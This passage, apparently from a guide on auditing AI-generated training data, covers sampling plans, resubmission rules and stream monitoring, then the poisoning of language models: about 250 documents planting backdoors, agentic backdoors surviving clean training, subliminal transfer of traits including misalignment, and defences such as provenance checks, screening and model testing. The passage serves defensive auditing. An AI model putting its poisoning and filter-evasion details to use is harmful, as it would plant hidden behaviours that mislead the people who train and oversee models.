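Removing duplicates has the same effect as filtering. If 30,000 surplus copies are all correct, deleting them raises the defect rate from 2% to 2.9%. Again, the auditor can recount the sampled pairs that remain, as long as the rule for choosing which copy to keep didn't depend on the sample.

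When the team mixes the batch with other data, the verdict still applies to the batch but not to the mixture, whose overall quality can look acceptable even if one source is bad.

Repeating a source over several training passes leaves the file unchanged but alters what the model sees. If source s has Nₛ pairs with defect rate pₛ and training reads each of them wₛ times, the defect rate during training is

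$$p_{\text{train}}=\frac{\sum_s w_s N_s p_s}{\sum_s w_s N_s}$$

The batch with 90,000 older pairs at 1% wrong answers and 10,000 newer ones at 10% has a defect rate of 1.9%. If training uses each older pair once and each newer pair four times, 900 + 4,000 of the 130,000 uses involve wrong answers, which is 3.8%. Using the same newer pairs ten times each would raise this to 5.7%, above the bad level.

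The auditor can allow for this by sampling readings instead of pairs. She lists each pair as many times as training will read it, draws 132 entries with replacement, and counts a pair twice if she draws it twice. If training reads the newer pairs four times, the plan (132, 3) accepts the batch 26% of the time, compared with 76% when she samples from the plain file. She needs to know the training weights beforehand. If they change, she has to estimate each source's rate separately and combine the estimates with the formula.

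Late additions had no chance of being sampled, so the verdict doesn't cover them. Adding 5,000 uninspected pairs to a batch with 1% wrong answers could leave the combined rate anywhere from 0.95% to 5.7%. The team should inspect the additions as a separate batch or draw a new sample from the combined list.

### Resubmitting a rejected batch

A bad batch with a 10% chance of passing one inspection has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of passing at least one of five independent inspections. Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines, describes drug manufacturers that repeat a test until it passes and then disregard the failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it "unscientific and objectionable".

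The guidance distinguishes retesting from resampling. Retesting means testing more of the original sample material, for example to find out whether an instrument malfunctioned. For the generated pairs, this would mean having a second reviewer judge the same 132 pairs. Resampling means testing other units from the batch, such as 132 new pairs. The FDA wants the maximum number of retests fixed in advance. If the investigation finds no laboratory error, a later pass can't cancel the original failure, and all the results count towards the decision.

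Suppose an auditor finds nine wrong answers in 132 pairs, and the data team persuades her to draw another 132, of which three are wrong. The second sample passes on its own, and with the Beta(1, 49) prior it gives a 1.8% probability that more than 5% of the answers are wrong. The two samples together contain 12 wrong answers in 264, which gives a probability of 21%.

The FDA warns against averaging a failed result with later ones because the average hides how much they differ. An auditor can pool the counts from two random samples of one frozen batch to estimate its defect rate, but should still report each sample's result. A large gap between the results may mean that the reviewers applied different standards or that somebody changed the batch.

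If the team wants to allow a second try, it has to plan for one, because the plan (132, 3) already uses 9.9 points of the 10% consumer's risk. With m independent tries, a batch that passes each with probability P passes overall with probability

$$1-(1-P)^m$$

Darmawan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative Quality Determination by Integrating Process Incapability Index into Variable Sampling Plan Design*, use this formula to design plans in which both risks cover all the permitted tries. They assume that handling a lot again does not improve it. The plans are for measurements on a scale. Darmawan and colleagues report that each try needs roughly 25% to 50% fewer items than a single-sample plan.

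The saving per try can be misleading, because some batches need more than one try. For the generated pairs, the smallest plan with two tries is (124, 2), which takes an average of 140 inspections for a batch with 1% wrong answers and 242 for one with 5%. The double-sampling plan of 69 + 69 pairs takes only 103 and 105, respectively, because it adds the second sample to the first instead of ignoring the first result. A planned second sample with pooled counts is therefore better when the batch hasn't changed.

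The old sample doesn't describe the new pairs in a regenerated batch, but it is still evidence about the process that produced them. If the team only changes the random seed of a generator with a 5% defect rate, each new batch of 100,000 will have close to 5% wrong answers, and five regenerations give the same 41% chance of passing. A regeneration without a real change to the process should therefore count as another try, and the failed result should stay in the prior.

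If the team has found and fixed a cause of the defects, such as a badly worded prompt, it has a new process and can reset the prior. A stricter plan is still sensible because the fix may not have worked. The plan (259, 5) has a consumer's risk of 1%, so a failed repair adds only about one percentage point to the risk from the first inspection. The team should also set a limit, perhaps two regenerations, after which it must change the generator or check every pair.

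### When the inspecting judge has shaped the data

Each resubmission gives a bad batch another chance to pass, even if the inspector's error rates stay the same. If the team filters or tunes the data using the same judge that later inspects it, the judge's error rates also change.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% inspects a batch of 100,000 pairs, of which 5% have wrong answers. The judge flags 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong answers and 2,850 correct ones, and the team deletes them all. This reduces the error rate to 1.1%, with 1,000 wrong answers among the remaining 93,150 pairs. If the same judge then inspects those pairs and repeats its earlier verdicts, it will flag none of them. The remaining wrong answers are the ones it missed, so its sensitivity on this batch is zero, whatever the earlier calibration showed.

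Tuning a generator can do more harm, because it can produce new mistakes that the judge tends to miss. Suppose 5% of the answers are still wrong after tuning, but the judge catches only a tenth of them. It flags about 3.35% of the pairs. Correcting this figure with the old sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated defect rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

Proofs by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) support the need for outside checks. They show that labels from the items a filter selects cannot, on their own, give any useful limit on what the filter missed, so the excluded items must be sampled too. To rule out m missed items among N₀ excluded ones, any valid audit needs on the order of N₀/m labels, even if each item is chosen based on earlier results. For the 93,150 unflagged pairs, ruling out 1,000 wrong answers with 95% confidence takes a random sample of 278 with none wrong.

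A fresh inspector is a person or model whose verdicts were not used to filter or tune the data. A different model may still miss errors that the first judge missed, so people should check at least part of the sample.

The team also needs fresh samples, even if the inspector is perfect. Suppose it tries ten prompts, all of which produce 3% wrong answers, and checks 132 outputs from each. There is a 62% chance that at least one prompt will show no more than one wrong answer, and at least one will almost certainly pass the plan (132, 3). If the team reports the sample from the prompt with the fewest wrong answers, that prompt's advantage over the others is only luck. A new sample from it would pass 44% of the time, which is the correct probability for a 3% defect rate.

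Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow one sample to certify several filters, but only if the designers list every filter before anyone looks at the audit labels.

### Dodge's plan for a stream of outputs

Some outputs never form a natural batch, such as the answers of a chatbot that people use all day. In 1943 Harold Dodge proposed a plan for conveyor belts that suits this case. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

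1. Inspect every item until i in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items. As soon as one of them is defective, go back to step 1.

If items are defective independently with probability p, step 2 lasts 1/(fp) items on average, because each item has a chance fp of being both defective and inspected. Step 1 lasts (1 − qⁱ)/(pqⁱ) items on average, where q = 1 − p. Combining the two gives the long-run share of items inspected:

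$$F(p)=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

If the inspector replaces every defective item she finds with a sound one, the defect rate after inspection is p(1 − F). With i = 43 and f = 1/7, the plan gives:

| Defect rate before inspection | Share inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 38% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 94% | 0.6% |

The outgoing defect rate never exceeds about 2.0%, because worse quality leads to more inspection. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. If people do the checking, 100,000 answers would need about 1,020 hours of review even at a 1% defect rate, so the plan works best with quick checks, such as running generated code against tests.

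The limit also depends on the process being "in control", which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as a constant defect probability with independent items. *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes* (Sampath Kumar, 1983) examines the same plan when defects can come in runs and the inspector removes defective items without replacing them. The limit is then 2.09% for independent items but as high as 2.65% when neighbouring items are strongly correlated. A model that repeats a mistake across successive answers could produce such runs.

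Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit when the process is not in control. The worst process produces only sound items during full inspection and only defective ones during sampling. Each cycle then has 43 sound items followed by an average of seven defective ones, of which the inspector catches one, leaving six defects in 50 items, or 12%. Hryniewicz cites White's description of this process as the work of an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and considers it unrealistic. An operator can make it less likely by hiding from the generator which outputs will be checked.

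The plan's other weakness is that a single defect triggers full inspection. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed returning to full inspection only if a second defect appears among the next k sampled items, where k is usually equal to i. With k = 43, this happens 35% of the time at a 1% defect rate and 89% of the time at 5%. The change avoids many false alarms but delays the response to a real fault.

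### Switching rules for a series of batches

A team can also cut the stream into batches, for example of 10,000 outputs, and inspect each one. Under ISO 2859-1, if two of five successive batches fail, the team must switch to tightened inspection, which makes acceptance harder. Normal inspection resumes after five successive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until there is evidence that the producer has corrected the fault. Resubmitted batches do not count toward these five, because the rule covers only a batch's first inspection.

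The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows that good results lead to reduced inspection, which ends as soon as one batch fails. The standard's 2026 edition also adds a new way to start skipping batches. In the final draft, a producer whose last ten batches met the criteria could qualify to have only two of every five batches inspected, chosen at random. If the share of wrong answers then rises to 5%, the first rejection under the plan (132, 3) comes after 2.8 batches on average instead of 1.1, and the team will have used the skipped batches without checking them.

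The rules assume a single process, so a new version of the generating model should start a new series, without the reduced inspection that the previous version had qualified for.

### How quickly each method reacts to a jump

A Bayesian auditor can follow the stream with a prior that discounts old data by a factor r before each new sample. Suppose every sample has the same size and the defect rate jumps from 1% to 5%. If the samples contain the average number of wrong answers, the posterior mean after k batches at the new rate is approximately

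$$5\%-4\%\times r^k$$

She might raise an alarm when this mean exceeds 3%. If the discounted history counts as 50 pairs before each sample of 132, r is 0.27 and the mean reaches 3.9% after one average batch. With the monthly inspections and 350-day constant discussed earlier, r is 0.92 and the alarm comes at the ninth batch. Without discounting, ten good batches would delay the alarm to the eleventh bad batch, and a longer record would delay it further.

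The comparison assumes that each method routinely inspects 132 of every 10,000 outputs, about one in 76, and that the jump comes at the start of a batch. It uses the plan (132, 2) for tightened inspection.

| Method and signal | Average outputs before the signal at 5% | Average outputs between false signals at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge's plan, one wrong answer in the sample | 1,500 | 7,600 |
| Plan (132, 3), one rejected batch | 11,000 | 226,000 |
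| Bayesian mean above 3%, history worth 50 pairs | 14,000 | about 1.5 million |
| ISO rules, switch to tightened inspection | 22,000 | 1.6 million |
| ISO rules, sampling stops | 74,000 | over 30 million |
| Bayesian mean above 3%, 350-day constant | about 90,000 | practically never |

Dodge's plan reacts fastest by far, but its signal is weak evidence of a change, since even a good process produces one wrong answer in every 100 inspected. Each signal also triggers full inspection, which adds work. The Bayesian record with a short memory reacts faster than the switch to tightened inspection and gives false alarms about as rarely.

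Detecting a change quickly matters less when the team holds each batch until it is accepted or rejected, because a rejected batch then causes no harm, even if nobody yet knows that the process has changed. Under the plan (132, 3), an average of about 55 wrong answers get through in accepted batches between the jump and the first rejection. In Dodge's plan, outputs leave as they arrive, and an average of 75 uninspected wrong answers pass during each sampling phase, whatever the defect rate, because each wrong answer has one chance in 76 of being inspected. For a dangerous kind of error, the operator can calculate the probability of missing a jump for N outputs as (1 − fp)^N, where f is the fraction inspected and p is the new error rate. With one output in 76 inspected and a new rate of 5%, there is a 52% chance that the first 1,000 outputs pass without a signal.

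The team can combine the methods, using a fixed plan to accept or reject each batch and the discounted record to decide when to investigate the generator.

### Stored outputs and future outputs

The same audit supports different claims depending on whether a company publishes 100,000 stored model answers on its help pages or lets customers question the model directly.

The random draw is enough to judge the stored answers. The verdict remains valid after the company replaces the model, because the stored answers stay the same. It can still go out of date if the facts change, such as a price quoted in an answer, so the auditor should record the date of the requirement that the answers had to meet.

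A claim about future answers also requires assuming that the same process will produce them. Suppose reviewers read all 100,000 pairs without error and find exactly 1% wrong. They know the stored batch's defect rate exactly, but if the correlation within templates is 0.2, the long-run average for new templates of the same kind is still uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way. Individual templates will vary much more. If template rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 1%, about 3% of new templates would have more than 10% wrong answers.

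Even this calculation assumes that the new templates resemble the old ones. If customers ask about subjects that the templates never covered, the audit gives no direct evidence about the answers. An auditor who makes a claim about future outputs should therefore name the model version, settings and population of prompts it covers. If any of these changes, she should sample the new outputs before repeating the claim.

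## Recognising harms that the defect rate does not measure

Counting defects works for ordinary wrong answers because each does limited damage and a competent reviewer can recognise it. The count is a poor measure of harm when a few hundred items can cause most of it, when reviewers can't see it in any single item, or when it depends on the other data the team trains on.

### Finding 250 items in a billion

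Suppose a batch of N items contains m harmful ones and the auditor draws n at random. Each harmful item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and the chance that all of them escape is at most (1 − n/N)^m. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set this chance to a permitted risk δ and solve for the sample size:

$$n \ge N\left(1-\delta^{1/m}\right)$$

With δ at 5%, the auditor has a 95% chance of drawing at least one harmful item:

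| Items in the batch | Harmful items | Inspections needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 95,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 25,900 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 1,190 | 1.2% |
| 10 million | 250 | 119,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 250 | 11.9 million | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 2,500 | 1.2 million | 0.12% |

At three minutes an item, 11.9 million inspections would occupy about 300 people for a year. If a batch of a billion items contains 250 harmful ones, the plan (132, 3) has about one chance in 30,000 of drawing any of them. Even if it drew one, it would probably accept the batch, because it allows three defects.

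When the number of harmful items is fixed, the sample has to grow in proportion to the batch, whereas batch size hardly mattered for telling 1% wrong answers from 5%. This is because the rate of harmful items falls as the batch grows. Suppose an audit of a billion items must clear a harmless batch at least 95% of the time, and a batch with 250 harmful items at most 5% of the time. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound, the audit needs at least 3.6 million inspections on average when the batch is harmless, however the auditor chooses the items.

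These figures assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful items, the number of inspections needed doubles from 11.9 million to 23.8 million. If they also wrongly flag one sound item in a thousand, the smaller sample would produce about 11,900 false alarms and an average of at most three real finds. An audit that finds nothing gives only an upper limit on the rate. Meta reports the violations that people see least often on its platforms this way.

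### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The figure of 250 comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to training data to change a model's behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make very large datasets hard to poison.

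Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In models of every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a working backdoor, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In the largest dataset, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

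The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean data weakened another simple backdoor. Anthropic adds that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

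Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. With 0.1% of the initial data poisoned, the largest model still performed the planted action on 93% of test prompts for one kind of trigger and on about 10% for another, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate for the weaker trigger was 1.4%, in a single training run. The effect was much weaker than in the earlier study, which used only 250 documents, so 250 should not be treated as a general threshold.

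### Damage that comes in a step

The harm from poisoned documents depends on whether their number passes a threshold, so the linear loss function is wrong to assume that damage is additive. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents did almost nothing and 250 created a working backdoor. Under the linear loss function with D = 10B, 250 poisoned documents in a billion cause a loss of only 2,500B, while the whole corpus is worth about a billion B, so looking for them would seem a waste of money.

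The team can add the step to its calculation. Let H be the cost of a working backdoor, q the probability, given the sample, that the batch contains enough poisoned items to create one, and m the posterior mean rate of ordinary defects. Accepting the batch is then worthwhile if

$$q \le \frac{N(B-Dm)}{H}$$

Suppose each of the 100,000 question-and-answer pairs brings a benefit of B = $0.40, each wrong answer costs D = $4, and the mean share of wrong answers is 2%. The batch is then worth $32,000. If a backdoor would cost $10 million, the team should accept the batch only if q, the probability that it contains one, is at most 0.32%.

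Suppose the team assigns a 1% probability to the batch containing 250 poisoned pairs and a 99% probability to it containing none. Finding no poisoned pairs in a sample of 132 lowers the 1% only to 0.72%. Lowering it to 0.32% takes a sample of about 460 with no poisoned pairs, assuming that reviewers would recognise one. That is feasible for a batch of this size, but the same reduction for a billion documents would take about 4.6 million inspections.

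The audit history is also a weak basis for the initial 1% estimate, because an attacker may act only once, whereas the processes that cause ordinary mistakes tend to repeat them. The estimate has to be based on who could have changed the data and what they would gain.

### Traits that no single item shows

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from the teacher model that generated its training data, even though the data never mentions that trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that students trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to love owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

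Gisler and colleagues gave teacher models a favourite animal and had them paraphrase ordinary sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A model judge discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose their teacher's favourite animal more often than students of a neutral teacher did, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 points for eagles. When the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

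This harm breaks the assumption that defects are visible. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases on unrelated subjects, so a batch of them could easily pass an accuracy audit. Even if reviewers read every paraphrase, their sensitivity to this harm would be zero because they have nothing to recognise.

It is uncertain how general the effect is. Only two of the five animals in the paraphrase study showed a strong effect. The teacher and student in that study were copies of the same model, and results for pairs of different models have been mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. There is some evidence that the effect is not limited to LoRA. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also found transfer when they trained all of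 a model's weights, although in most of those runs the trait disappeared with further training.

### Data that is harmful only in combination

Clarke and colleagues mainly studied the effect of adding clean data to poisoned data, which can strengthen the poison's effect rather than dilute it. In one experiment, a model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the planted trait, a harmless habit of answering in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model showed the trait in 72% of its responses to prompts containing the trigger and in none of its responses to other prompts. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce the trait.

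They found the same pattern with a harmful trait. Without clean data, 6.7% of the model's responses were misaligned when the trigger was present. When 80% of the training set was clean, the share rose to 15.7%, while behaviour under an ordinary prompt hardly changed. They attribute this to the contrast with the clean examples, which teaches the model to connect the trait with the trigger.

Harm can fall as the share of poisoned data rises. In training sets of 30,000 examples, answering in German was most common, at 59%, when 30% of the data was poisoned. It did not occur when the data was all clean or all poisoned. A loss proportional to the defect rate would rank these three cases wrongly.

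The experiment shows that testing a batch separately from the rest of the training data can miss harms that appear when the two are combined. The poisoned examples looked harmless when tested on their own, and the clean examples were harmless, but the mixture was not.

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models on data that the researchers built for the purpose. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data had little effect on the poison or weakened it, instead of strengthening it. In one of those studies, subliminal transfer almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. In Clarke and colleagues' own test, general instruction data that did not resemble the poisoned examples produced no German answers.

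### Checking where the data came from

Provenance checks examine an item's origin instead of its content, so they can be useful even when inspecting the content would not reveal the harm. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly for unwanted traits. For the 100,000 pairs, the team would confirm that the file came from the approved model and prompts, that nobody altered it afterwards, and that the model had passed safety tests. It should also record whether the generator and the model being trained share the same base model, since the evidence for subliminal learning is strongest when they do.

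Good records also reduce the amount of data that needs checking. If the team can vouch for 99% of a billion documents, an attacker's 250 documents must be among the other 10 million. A 95% chance of drawing at least one of them then takes 119,000 inspections instead of 11.9 million. The smaller sample is enough only if the trusted 99% is clean, which this sample doesn't test.

Provenance records show where each item came from, so the team can remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. They can't show that a trusted source is harmless, and for text collected from the open web they may contain little more than a web address. Clarke and colleagues also warn that source-specific templates or tags could act as triggers. They suggest removing or standardising these before mixing data, though they have not tested this. The team should therefore keep its source records in a file separate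 from the text that the model reads.

### Sampling by suspicion

When harmful items look at all unusual, the auditor can inspect suspicious items more often. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. Leaving out the adjustment for how often people view each item, the chance of drawing item j is

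$$p_j=\frac{s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon}{\sum_k \left(s_k^{\gamma}+\varepsilon\right)}$$

where s is a risk score from a model and γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection.

The auditor then weights the results, as she did for flagged pairs. If y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for any other, the estimated number of harmful items after n draws with replacement is

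$$\hat K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Each draw selects an item with probability p and weights it by 1/p, so the two cancel and the estimate is right on average, even if the risk score is poor. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, a worse risk score left the estimate almost unbiased but widened its interval by up to 63%.

At Pinterest, weighting by risk raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, but too much weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the simulations, a weighting strength of γ = 1 made the interval 46% narrower than no risk weighting, but γ = 4 made it 2.9 times wider than γ = 1. This happens because a harmful item with a low score represents many others. If an auditor inspects 1,000 of 990 million low-risk documents and finds one harmful, her estimate of the number of harmful documents rises by 990,000. Dobi and colleagues have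 experts recheck such influential findings when the estimate moves unexpectedly.

Suppose 10 million of a billion documents have suspicious scores, and these include 200 of the 250 harmful ones. Inspecting a random 149,000 of the suspicious documents then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful document. A simple random sample of the whole corpus would need 80 times as many inspections for the same chance. Finding a harmful document is good reason to stop and investigate, but finding none doesn't clear the corpus, because an attacker may have written documents that get low scores. The minimum of 3.6 million inspections applies to weighted samples too if the guarantee has to hold wherever the harmful items are.

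### Screening every item

An automated screen can read the whole batch, so it doesn't depend on drawing the right items. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) screened a language model's training data for biology text that could help someone cause harm. The strongest version of the screen removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of the initial training documents. Another version passed some of these documents to a classifier, so fewer harmless documents were removed. The screening used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

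The screen's value depends on its recall. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, removing 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the backdoor to work. If an attacker planted 10,000, the screen would need 99% recall to leave 100. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall and point out that poison written as ordinary prose gives them little to detect.

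Recall is hard to measure when harmful items are rare. If people have confirmed F harmful items among those the screen flagged, and U is an upper limit on the number it missed, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bound is

$$\text{recall}\ge\frac{F}{F+U}$$

Suppose the screen caught F = 200 harmful documents and passed 990 million documents. If a random sample of 299 passed documents contains no harmful ones, the harmful share of passed documents is limited to 1%, but that still allows 9.9 million missed documents. The guaranteed recall is then only 0.002%. Showing a recall of at least 80% would require inspecting about 57 million passed documents and finding none harmful.

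The practical alternative is to test the screen on known harmful items. If it catches all of 299 randomly chosen examples, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 99% for items of that kind. She learns little about whether it would catch an attack that looks different, for the same reason that planted mistakes are a poor test of a judge.

Screening works best for harm that is visible in the text, such as a dangerous subject. For subliminal traits, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes early attempts to find subsets of a dataset that carry them or to detect a signal in the dataset's average internal representation. It also notes that existing methods of preventing trait transfer require knowing which trait to look for.

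### Testing the trained model

All these harms, whether they come from a few documents, invisible traits or a combination of datasets, would appear in the trained model, so testing that model is a way to look for them. O'Brien and colleagues checked their screen this way by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on screened and unscreened data. The models trained on screened data did much worse on tests of knowledge about the dangerous subject and as well as the others on unrelated tasks, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

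This kind of comparison suits the generated pairs. The team trains one small model on its full planned mixture and another on the same mixture without the batch, then looks for differences in behaviour. The full mixture matters because of the results on clean data. The comparison detects only traits that the test questions cover. Gisler and colleagues found the change in animal preferences because they asked 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times each, and few safety tests would include such questions.

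Backdoors are harder to detect because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. They also never performed the planted action on ordinary command-line requests. If 300 ordinary prompts produce no failures, the auditor has evidence about how the model handles ordinary prompts, but almost none about how it responds to a trigger. She can vary sources, names and contexts to look for a trigger, but she can't try every possible input.

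Anthropic nevertheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. For agents, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking commands before they run, restricting what the agent can access and requiring human approval for risky actions. These measures can limit the damage from a backdoor that every audit missed, since they don't depend on knowing the trigger.
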